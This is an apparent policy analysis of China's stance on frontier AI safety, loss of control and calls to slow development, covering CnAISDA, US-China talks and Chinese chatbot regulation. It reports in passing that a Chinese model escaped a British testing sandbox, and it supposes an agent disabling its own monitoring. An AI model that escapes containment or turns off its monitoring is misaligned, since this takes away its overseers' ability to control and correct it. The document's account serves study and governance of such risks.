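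CnAISDA represents China in talks with foreign institutes and advises the government, but it has no known power over companies. Fu Ying said it had government support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a separate budget. Britain's institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's address was at Tsinghua, and its website appeared to exist only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

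In its document on early-warning thresholds, circulated at the Paris summit, CnAISDA also called for the world to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". This comes closer to restraint than anything Xi has said in public, but it was a request to the international community and did not bind Chinese developers.

CnAISDA was still meeting and presenting its members' research in July 2026, when it brought more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants to a closed-door session in Shanghai. According to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, Yao named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He also presented his team's work on automated testing of frontier models. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Lab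 described a "maturity model" for AI safety capability. Regulators could eventually base rules on tools like these, but until they do, companies don't have to use them.

### "AI safety in parallel"

Six days after Xi's speech in Shanghai, Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) proposed a way for the two countries to reduce risks without trusting each other. Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now, but that each government can make its own AI safer because this protects its national security, whatever the other does. He calls this "AI safety in parallel".

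Under the proposal, officials and researchers would share some information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities. They might compare tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator. Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build better models, so Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He argues that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, each country would probably want even an adversary to use it.

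The talks would also help each side judge how much thought the other had given to a risk. If Chinese officials said they took loss of control seriously, a detailed discussion would often show whether they had done any serious work on it. Sheehan does not want the talks to become a trade in which China offers more safety in return for looser controls on chip exports. If that is all Chinese officials want, he says, the Americans should walk away.

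His proposal assumes that at least some Chinese officials want safer AI for their own reasons, but not that they want slower AI. He expects both countries to keep advancing the technology. He recommends that Americans learn from parts of China's regulatory system, partly because it "didn't dramatically slow down innovation". Such rules could still cause small delays that count as restraint, but he is one of the main advocates of Beijing's sincerity and does not claim a large effect on the pace of development.

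### From belief to binding decisions

It is much easier to show that advisers worry about AI than that their worry has changed what companies must do. Singer and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the government probably supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. They also found that the network had not yet led to substantive safety policies at home, such as rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models.

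In 2024 Sheehan suggested watching for whether Beijing gave more power to institutions that focus on frontier safety, or required developers to run the tests that Chinese laboratories had designed. Creating a body like the British or American AI safety institute would be an even stronger signal, but CnAISDA still falls short of that.

Some observers also question how far the scientists have persuaded the leadership. Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that existential risk is not central to Chinese AI policy. He says Chinese companies believe that runaway self-improvement is still a long way off, and policymakers seem to agree. He sees only limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously. Sheehan himself told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Xi regards AI as a way to boost many industries, and that China's leaders, unlike American safety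 advocates, have not spent years interpreting each new development as a step towards AGI.

The evidence probably also overstates official concern. Carnegie's researchers rely partly on interviews, and Concordia AI organises safety discussions in China. The people who talk to either group about catastrophic risk are likely to be more worried than the average official.

The Carnegie researchers reply, in part, that policy can change quickly. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing's balance between control and growth shifts with its view of the economy and of China's technological position. If so, the emphasis on growth since 2023 may not last. Singer and colleagues add that a major AI accident could quickly turn attention back to risk.

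*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) also cautions against taking Beijing's public hostility to a slowdown at face value. Amodei's September essay had called for tighter chip controls on China as well as slower development. The foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering", and Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang argue that officials were mainly objecting to how Amodei talked about China, and paid much less attention to the idea of a slowdown. This is persuasive because Beijing was raising one of the same dangers itself. On 14 September, the day China Daily attacked the proposal, TC260 warned in its updated framework of AI's tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*.

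Some influential members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in slowing development as one possible response. The two researchers stress that the wider community does not support a slowdown. One would expect advisers to express interest in a slowdown privately before policy changed. But Chinese scientists had by then been voicing such worries for about six years, so an order for any company to slow down may still be far off.

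## The view that the concern is mostly rhetoric and serves other aims

In July 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project warned that Western researchers were reading their own worries into Chinese statements about AI safety. He was replying to Sheehan, Singer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville argued that when Chinese regulators write about AI *anquan*, they mainly mean the Party's political security. He did not object to talks on catastrophic risk.

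Other sceptics think talk of AI safety also serves diplomatic aims. It can win China support among developing countries and at the UN, and it gives officials an argument against American export controls. If they are right, leaders could keep voicing the concern for years without any laboratory having to delay a model.

### Political control under the name of safety

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Huawei, pledged to test their models for safety during development. Singer cited the pledge as part of the evidence that Chinese and Western thinking had converged, and saw "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers on preventing catastrophic risks.

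Colville notes that ten of the 17 signatories contributed to a series of AI safety standards that the CAC released in March 2025. The standards require developers to guard against 31 main risks. Some of these match international practice, but violations of "core socialist values" head the list, including "undermining national unity and social stability". Developers must also prepare at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least once a month.

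One of the main drafting bodies helped produce sample questions that give a better idea of what the tests are for. The questions check whether a model treats human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and whether it treats academic research or public art as possible forms of extremism.

Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models recommended none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but added praise for the government's efforts. When Colville asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that there had been none.

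This is good evidence that political content comes first when Chinese developers prepare a model for approval. But asking three chatbots a few questions cannot show whether a company also tests for deception or escape. Colville acknowledges that companies have internal safety benchmarks.

The regulator's concerns have also broadened since Colville wrote. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real-world systems, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. That has little to do with censorship. Colville's claim that *anquan* chiefly means political security may still be true. Chan, who made a similar claim that same month, thinks officials worry more about chatbots saying the wrong thing about Tiananmen Square, or helping to set off a mass movement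 against the Party, than about runaway systems. But it is no longer plausible that officials mean only political security.

### Standing in the Global South and at the UN

In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, acting as host after attending the British-led summit of 2023 as a guest. According to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026), the organization's 29 founding members include Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the EU, and observers described it as a deliberate attempt to set up a parallel, China-led track for governing AI.

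A government that wants to lead global rule-making on AI has to sound responsible, and warning about losing control helps it do so. Such warnings also fit Beijing's preference for the UN, where developing countries have most of the votes. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, answering questions about AI risk in September 2026, said that "no single country or enterprise" could solve the problem and that the UN should have the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

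This motive explains a lot about where Chinese leaders make their warnings and how they phrase them, but not why they make warnings that foreigners were never meant to notice, such as the Party's instruction to members in a 2024 study guide not to sacrifice safety for development. The list of founding members is poor evidence either way, since an organisation with the same members could run serious safety tests or none.

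### Export controls as a safety risk

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities released on 14 September 2026, lists foreign export controls as a safety risk. Sceptics can cite this as a clear example of safety language serving other aims. Export controls can leave a company short of chips, but they do not make its AI more likely to escape human control. Under this classification, officials could describe a subsidy for a domestic chip factory as a safety measure, even though it would help developers train larger models. The listing also gives Chinese diplomats a reason to raise American trade policy in any discussion of AI safety.

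ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that some critics fear Beijing will use AI talks as "performative cover" for complaints about export controls. At the only round of AI talks with the Biden administration, in Geneva in 2024, foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation, and the two sides made no meaningful progress.

China has since raised AI governance alongside export controls with other countries. According to the Arabic news site Elbalad, a 2026 joint statement by Foreign Minister Wang Yi and his Dutch counterpart called for international governance of military AI and continued dialogue on export controls. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines China needs to produce advanced chips.

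But Beijing does not seem to be using safety talk simply to get American chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips. Beijing may still want Washington to lift its controls on better chips and on chipmaking machines. The framework that includes the export-control item lists that trade grievance alongside a frontier risk, recursive self-improvement.

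### How Beijing answered the call for a slower pace

The calls from American laboratories in 2026 for slower AI development were close to a natural experiment on Chinese officials' motives. One would expect officials who cared only about the danger of losing control of AI to discuss the proposal on its merits, and officials who cared only about rivalry with the United States to attack it without mentioning the danger.

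In June and July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Sheehan and Zhuang found that some mainstream Chinese media covered these statements, but that the Chinese government did not respond at first.

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September was different because it was also about China. He wrote that America's ability to slow down depended on its lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. To protect that lead he wanted tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The replies came over the next four days:

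- **Sunday 13 September.** Global Times said the real purpose was to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. It added that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control".
- **Monday 14 September.** China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers, called the American proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. It compared them to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. At the foreign ministry, Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Framework 3.0 came out the same day.
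- **Tuesday 15 September.** Guo took a milder line. He said that because AI was developing so fast, governments should calibrate regulation and "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He also said that Beijing gave equal weight to development and security.
- **Wednesday 16 September.** Global Times returned to the attack. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, it quoted experts who said that the American laboratories calling for a slowdown and the American politicians opposing one both wanted to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted: "No company will actually slow down."

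CNA carries the first two days' remarks, and ETV Bharat the ministry's statement of 15 September.

Guo's statement on Tuesday followed Xi's July speech almost clause by clause, so it was not a change of position. A sceptic can fairly call it recitation. Still, the ministry could have left the line out that week, when it made Beijing sound closer to Amodei, but chose to repeat it.

The editorials fit Sheehan and Zhuang's view that officials objected mainly to how Amodei talked about China. The editorials accused American companies of smearing China to justify export controls, enormous spending and regulation that would keep out competitors. Sheehan and Zhuang also found scepticism in the wider Chinese technology and policy community about Amodei's motives and whether his plan could work.

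Over the summer, Chinese officials did not respond to earlier calls for a slowdown, which said less about China. Their silence supports this interpretation, but Amodei's essay also attracted far more attention than those calls, which could explain some of the difference in response. Nor does their silence mean that they endorsed a slowdown. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China was certainly not open to a slowdown on American companies' terms, according to Enikos's summary of a Guardian report. He thinks Beijing sees AI as essential to national sovereignty and the calls as an attempt to lock in the American lead.

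On the same Sunday as the first Global Times editorial, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article in a government outlet about the dangers of advanced AI. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of systems that could endanger China's most critical computer networks. He called for much stronger AI security.

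Chen's warning fits the sceptics' view in two ways. First, he described a threat from American models, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government testing sandbox the month before. Second, the remedy for vulnerable power grids or communications networks is stronger cyber defence, which might well include more capable Chinese AI. However, foreign threats are a security minister's job, so he would probably write about American models even if he also worried about Chinese ones. The article shows that at least part of the leadership takes the danger of powerful AI seriously, but it gives no reason to think he wants Chinese laboratories to slow down.

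### The US-China dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI after their Beijing summit in May 2026. Officials held the first session in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to the commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent chaired it, UDN reports. Holding it within trade talks would worry anyone who suspects that Beijing wants to trade safety promises for chips, but the Americans had agreed to the arrangement, and the Treasury Secretary was their lead negotiator.

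During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to a dialogue on AI risks and benefits. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the channel had no starting date, and the governments had not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

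Some of the proposed subjects were close to loss of control. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. On 10 November he said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted Americans to have "no illusions" about their differences with China. Most of this detail came from Bessent. The Chinese ministries spoke mainly about principles and the role of the UN, so it is hard to tell how much of the agenda Beijing wanted.

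On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been able to rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Three days later, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and asked for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Xi may have meant what he said about AI, but he also had a pressing reason to find something he and Trump could agree on.

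Bessent announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put the new agreement in a written statement.

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, but neither appears to have published an outcome by early December. Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, that they should next discuss what developers must do before they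 release a system. That would bring the talks much closer to restraint, because an alert channel could help to contain an accident but is used only after something has gone wrong.

### Mixed motives in Beijing and Washington

The sceptics have shown that talk of AI safety is useful to Beijing in at least three ways, but the concern could still be sincere. Governments often warn of dangers that they both believe in and find convenient, and a Party leader who sincerely feared losing control of AI would still want better chips, influence at the UN and chatbots that follow the Party line.

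American statements would fail the same test, yet few people would conclude that nobody in Washington or San Francisco is really worried. Amodei combined his warning with a request for measures against Chinese competitors. Bessent, who wanted human judgement "firmly in command" of AI, also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chen makes much the same argument with the countries reversed. Trump called fears about AI a scam in September and told the Shenzhen summit in November that "we have to be careful", while rejecting any global regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race with China has distorted debate about AI governance in both countries.

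A better test is how Beijing acts when safety conflicts with its other goals. Sceptics can point to the period after ChatGPT's release, when China's leaders believed they were behind. Singer and Sheehan describe how Beijing put economic stimulus and flexible regulation first to help Chinese companies catch up. If officials relax their rules whenever China falls behind, the concern may never restrain anyone at the frontier.

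Yet the main rule that regulators softened in 2023 was about what chatbots may say, and political control is the one aim that every sceptic agrees the Party sincerely holds. Beijing can evidently care a great deal about something and still compromise on it when strict rules seem likely to do too much harm to Chinese AI companies.

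## The view that the concern is sincere but does not call for slowing down

On this view, Chinese leaders sincerely fear losing control of AI but think stopping work would be a worse mistake, because they believe officials can manage the danger as it grows and are more afraid of falling behind the United States. Johanna Costigan's forecast that Beijing would promote AGI and look for ways to govern it is consistent with this view. So is a September 2026 Reuters description of China as treating advanced AI as "powerful but manageable", carried in The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*.

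The argument has four premises:

1. Chinese leaders regard loss of control as a real danger.
2. They believe that standards, testing and supervision can contain it while development continues.
3. They think its most serious forms are still some way off.
4. They regard falling behind as the greater danger.

If all four are true, we would expect Beijing to regulate AI more and more closely without asking anyone to hold back a more capable model. Regulation could still restrain developers somewhat, since a compulsory safety test costs money and may delay a release by weeks, but it would not pause development.

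### A danger that officials think they can manage

There is fairly good evidence that officials see a real danger. Xi has used the technical term for loss of control, and the CAC's 2025 framework added a principle of "preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website described the principle as a guard against risks to human survival.

There is also good evidence that Chinese officials think they can manage the risk. In Shanghai, Xi responded to faster progress in AI by calling for faster work on safeguards. In the May 2026 agent guidelines, officials told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Officials would have little reason to issue such instructions if they thought no safeguard could work.

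The sandbox escapes of July and August 2026 suggest that they may be wrong about that. But this reading is about what Beijing believes, so it could explain Beijing's behaviour even if the belief is mistaken.

Chan says the Chinese see runaway self-improvement as distant because their computing power is limited and their progress is slower. He asks why China would agree to slow down if it sees no crisis coming. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted by Thompson, says Chinese scientists tend to imagine human-level AI emerging slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine software that rapidly improves itself. A gradual process would give regulators time to notice trouble and respond. Qian links the Chinese view to the country's strength in manufacturing and its shortage of chips, so that view might change if chips became plentiful.

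Some laboratories may expect faster progress than the government does. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 as evidence that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. He said the firms see themselves as fast followers and expect American laboratories to do the hard work on security and alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), which they think they can build on.

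This would explain how a company could believe in the danger and hurry anyway. However, the strategy depends on the Americans staying ahead, solving the problems and letting others learn the solutions, so it would stop working for a Chinese company that took the lead.

### Falling behind as the greater danger

After regulators softened the generative AI rule in 2023, Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI, published an analysis titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Singer and Sheehan say the phrase is common in Party circles. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society saw the same fear of falling behind in the 2025 study session. In Webster and Loke, he interprets Xi's call for home-grown chips and software as a response to what the leadership probably considers an existential threat.

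Not all party texts rank the dangers this way. The 2024 study guide put safety first, which nearly contradicts Zhang's title. Officials could find a party slogan to support either slowing a project or speeding it up.

Eric Xu of Huawei made catching up sound like a condition for taking safety seriously. On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Xu told reporters in Shanghai that American developers, with their massive computing power, might perceive risks that Chinese developers could not. He said Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too. He also wanted a balance between driving development and managing risk. An Oxford researcher agreed with Xu's premise (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*).

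The premise is plausible, because some failures may appear only in very capable systems, but it doesn't follow that Chinese companies should hurry to build such systems. They could learn about many of these failures from American incident reports, and OpenAI had promised that same week to disclose unexpected model behaviour regularly. Some of the risks are already visible in China. Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist in The Korea Times who thinks both countries are wrong to accelerate, points to a DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang, that warns of "untrustworthy" behaviour by agents.

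Xu is also a businessman, not a government official. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the equipment for training advanced models, so it stands to gain from faster development, although Xu said the same day that the company could not make enough equipment to meet demand. His remark shows the thinking of one influential executive but is weak evidence of the government's view.

### AI Plus and the most capable models

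AI Plus was still mostly a slogan in mid-2025. On 26 August 2025, the State Council published a document on how to carry it out in six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation. In CSET's translation, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China is supposed to have entered a new stage of an "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

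Nobody seems to know exactly what these percentages measure. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan says he asked several people whether the percentages covered the six areas or the whole economy and got different answers. He thinks the targets are close to impossible to meet but matter as a signal that the leadership will reward officials who promote AI. Chongqing's city government responded in December 2025 with a faster schedule than the national one, aiming for 70 percent by 2026 and 80 percent by 2027.

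Sheehan found no claim in the document that AGI would drive these changes, and relatively little about frontier development. He expected AI Plus to be the Party's largest effort in the coming years to direct scarce money, chips and talent, so he took its contents as a sign that applications were the top priority. Some analysts, including Julian Gewirtz, have asked whether the public emphasis on applications could be meant to hide work on AGI, a possibility Sheehan could not rule out.

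Other accounts do not settle the question. According to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, panellists broadly agreed that the plan deliberately plays down frontier AI, but a government with a secret AGI programme would probably encourage people to say the same. The South China Morning Post noted that the plan stops short of pursuing AGI, but saw wider ambitions in its emphasis on foundational capabilities.

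Economic goals explain the focus on applications without any worry about loss of control, so that focus isn't restraint. AI Plus doesn't stop a laboratory like DeepSeek from pursuing AGI. Focusing on applications could slow frontier work a little, since a chip that runs a hospital's diagnostic software isn't available to train a new model. But it could also speed that work up, since companies that sell useful agents earn money and have a reason to build better ones.

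The plan supports the view that Beijing considers AI manageable. Its targets include agents, which regulators associated with "operational loss of control" nine months later. A government that thought people could not control agents would be unlikely to want them throughout the economy. The State Council also included some safeguards. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, it called for better laws and ethical rules and for officials to "optimise" safety assessment and the filing system, which could mean making them stricter or just quicker.

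Chongqing's municipal government pursues both aims at once in its later AI plan for 2026 to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). Officials aim for more than 90 percent adoption and a basically complete system of safety governance by 2030, so they do not intend to finish the safety system before spreading the technology.

AI Plus also complicates this reading. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argues in the DigiChina collection that China believes it can win its competition with the United States through AI adoption, without racing to AGI. If so, Beijing should be able to tolerate a delay to the largest training runs, because factories and hospitals could keep using existing models. Its unwillingness to propose a delay suggests that it wants frontier models more than AI Plus implies, or that it distrusts any slowdown that would preserve an American lead.

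### Swings between control and growth

In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan offered an explanation of why Beijing might act on its concern later, even if it was not doing so then. They argued that China's leaders loosen their grip on AI when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. The economy matters too, because leaders are more willing to risk hurting companies when growth is healthy. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

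| Period | How China saw its own AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US, or ahead, in key areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rule on generative AI; more influence for economic planners |
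| From early 2025 | Confident, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Unsettled |

During the crackdown, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party thought strict rules would do little harm to progress until the release of ChatGPT changed their minds.

If China's leaders sincerely fear losing control of AI, the model predicts that they will still put growth first and leave developers largely alone while they think China is behind. Leaders without that fear would do the same, so we can't infer from the absence of a slowdown in that period whether the fear is sincere. We can also infer little about what the leaders would do once Chinese models caught up.

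The model is less helpful for predicting what kind of tightening to expect. In the crackdown, officials fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, stopped the share listing of its affiliate Ant Group, and made platforms register their algorithms. These measures gave the Party more power over companies, data and online content, but had almost nothing to do with AI escaping human control. A confident Beijing might impose more measures like these and still let laboratories train whatever models they liked.

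Catching up might not make leaders feel secure enough to slow down, either. They tightened the rules in 2020, when they believed China was strong in the technologies that mattered to them. In a close race, China could lose the lead through a six-month delay, so leaders might be even less willing to accept one than when China was well behind.

The record is also short, with only one clear swing to control and one back to growth. Until 2025, technological confidence and the economy moved together, so their effects are hard to separate. Singer and Sheehan themselves say that the combination of strong AI companies and a weak economy makes Beijing's next moves harder to predict.

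It is not even clear how strong China thinks it is in AI. In January 2026, figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that the country had only a slim chance of catching up with the US, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). By September, Global Times said the gap had almost closed. Either assessment could be used to explain a policy after the fact. Beijing's work on a mandatory standard for agents fits the idea that confidence brings tighter rules, and this time the rules concern a hazard close to loss of control. But regulators might have started that work just because agents had become common and begun to misbehave.

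### A concern that never justifies delay

Critics can object that a concern which never justifies a delay is impossible to distinguish from no concern at all. When China is behind, its leaders can say it has to catch up, and when it is level, they can say it must not lose ground. If it were ahead, they could argue for protecting the lead, so they would always have a reason not to slow down, however sincere the concern about safety.

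Defenders of this reading can reply that delay is only one possible sign of concern. Aviation regulators fear crashes, but they certify aircraft rather than ask manufacturers to design new ones more slowly. Beijing could likewise show that it takes loss of control seriously by making companies pay for demanding tests and tightening the requirements as models improve. A government with no real concern would have little reason to do either.

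This is a reasonable reply, but certification matters because an aircraft can fail it. The manufacturer then has to fix the fault before selling the plane, even if a foreign rival reaches the market first. Chinese leaders have not publicly said what test result would stop a frontier training run. The agent standard could give regulators grounds to keep an unsafe product off the market, but the company might still be free to train a more powerful model while fixing it.

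Those who argue that restraint will come later would similarly have to say in advance what would make delay worthwhile. One example is a Chinese model that matched the best American ones and repeatedly escaped from its testers. Some of the policy experts who spoke to Sheehan and Zhuang were already interested in a slower pace, so the idea is at least available to officials. If such a model appeared and Beijing still let its developer train a stronger one without fixing the problem, it would matter little in practice whether the leaders' concern was sincere.

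## What Chinese rules require of frontier AI developers

Chinese rules require AI developers to test their models' outputs, check their training data and report serious cyber incidents. But no rule in force by autumn 2026 appears to require them to test specifically for loss of control, report warning signs of it, or stop training because of them. Officials have described the hazard in growing detail since 2024, mostly in documents that are not legally binding on companies. A mandatory safety standard for AI agents could add requirements on loss of control, but officials were still drafting it in September 2026.

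### What happens to a company that ignores a rule

The consequences depend on the legal form of the document:

| Type of document | Example | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Law or binding regulation | Cybersecurity Law; 2023 measures on generative AI | Warnings, fines or suspension of the service |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Labelling of AI-generated content | It may not lawfully provide the product or service |
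| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Security of training data | No direct penalty, but it may struggle to show that it meets a binding rule |
| Policy document or non-binding framework | AI Safety Governance Framework; May 2026 agent policy | No direct penalty, but regulators may hold it against the company |

The boundaries in the table are less firm than they appear. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV that the AI Safety Governance Framework is not a mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). He also thought companies could earn customers' trust by following it.

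Guidance about loss of control could also become a requirement after a few years. A commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews describes the framework feeding into national standards, then industry rules, then the way companies grade their own risks. Until that happens, a developer that ignores the guidance may annoy its regulator but has not broken the law.

### Registration tests what a model says

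The main binding rule on chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Companies whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice, this covers most public chatbots, which companies must register before launch.

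TC260's requirements of February 2024 specify what the assessment should examine. The developer draws at least 1,000 questions from its test bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. In separate samples, the model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The 5 percent limit stops developers from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. TC260 later turned these requirements into a recommended national standard.

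The document limits how many politically unacceptable answers a model may give, but it sets no such limit for deception or self-replication. A company could therefore run its own tests for deception and fail them badly without putting its registration at risk.

Tests of language output alone also cannot show whether an agent will turn a mistake into an action, such as opening a door or making a payment, as the law firm Han Kun points out in an article on AI in robots. The firm recommends testing the whole chain from the model's judgement to the action. It also warns that a registration covers a particular company, model version, set of functions and test conditions, which may not match a product later built with the model. For example, a Chinese laboratory could register a chatbot, and a customer could then connect the same model to a company's servers, where the registration would be little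 guide to its behaviour.

Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model (for example by further training) and report the matter to the authorities. Regulators can suspend the service of a company that refuses to correct a violation. But the duty to report depends on illegal content, and an agent that disabled its own monitoring software during an internal test would not necessarily have produced any.

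The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Regulators did this to avoid burdening research, and it lets a laboratory train a model and use it in-house for months before registration applies. The measures' rules on training data do affect how the models behind public services are trained, but they cover matters such as lawful sources, personal information and intellectual property.

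### Three versions of the framework

The clearest official descriptions of loss of control are in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Version 1.0 (2024) listed the danger that AI might "seize control from humans" last among its risks. It classed this as an ethical risk that might arise in the future, and placed it after discrimination and the disruption of traditional social order.

The first version offered almost no remedy. Its two technical measures against ethical risks were to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and to equip AI systems in government and other critical sectors with emergency controls. Emergency controls might help an operator shut down a faulty system at a power company, but neither measure would help a developer find out whether a model could copy itself to another computer.

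One proposal in Version 1.0 could have led to a rule for frontier models. It called for registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had passed "a certain threshold", and for requiring safety protection for them from design and research through to maintenance. This would have covered a powerful model based on its capabilities, even if the public never used it. TC260 did not say where the threshold should be, and the existing registration requirement still applies only to services offered to the public.

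TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. The new version adds a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence to the scenario, before the AI seeks power, The Straits Times reports. It also makes preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Lab, called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance, because the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. China Daily quotes his commentary, which the CAC published on its website.

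Version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), a summary by SESEC, a European standards project in China. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the framework called for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks. Developers could eventually use such guidelines to determine which capabilities are too dangerous to release, but TC260 did not supply any.

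In a report later in 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term (AI Safety in China, issue 24). The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. If officials shared the think tank's view, that may explain why they wrote rules for existing products first.

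### Version 3.0 describes a present danger

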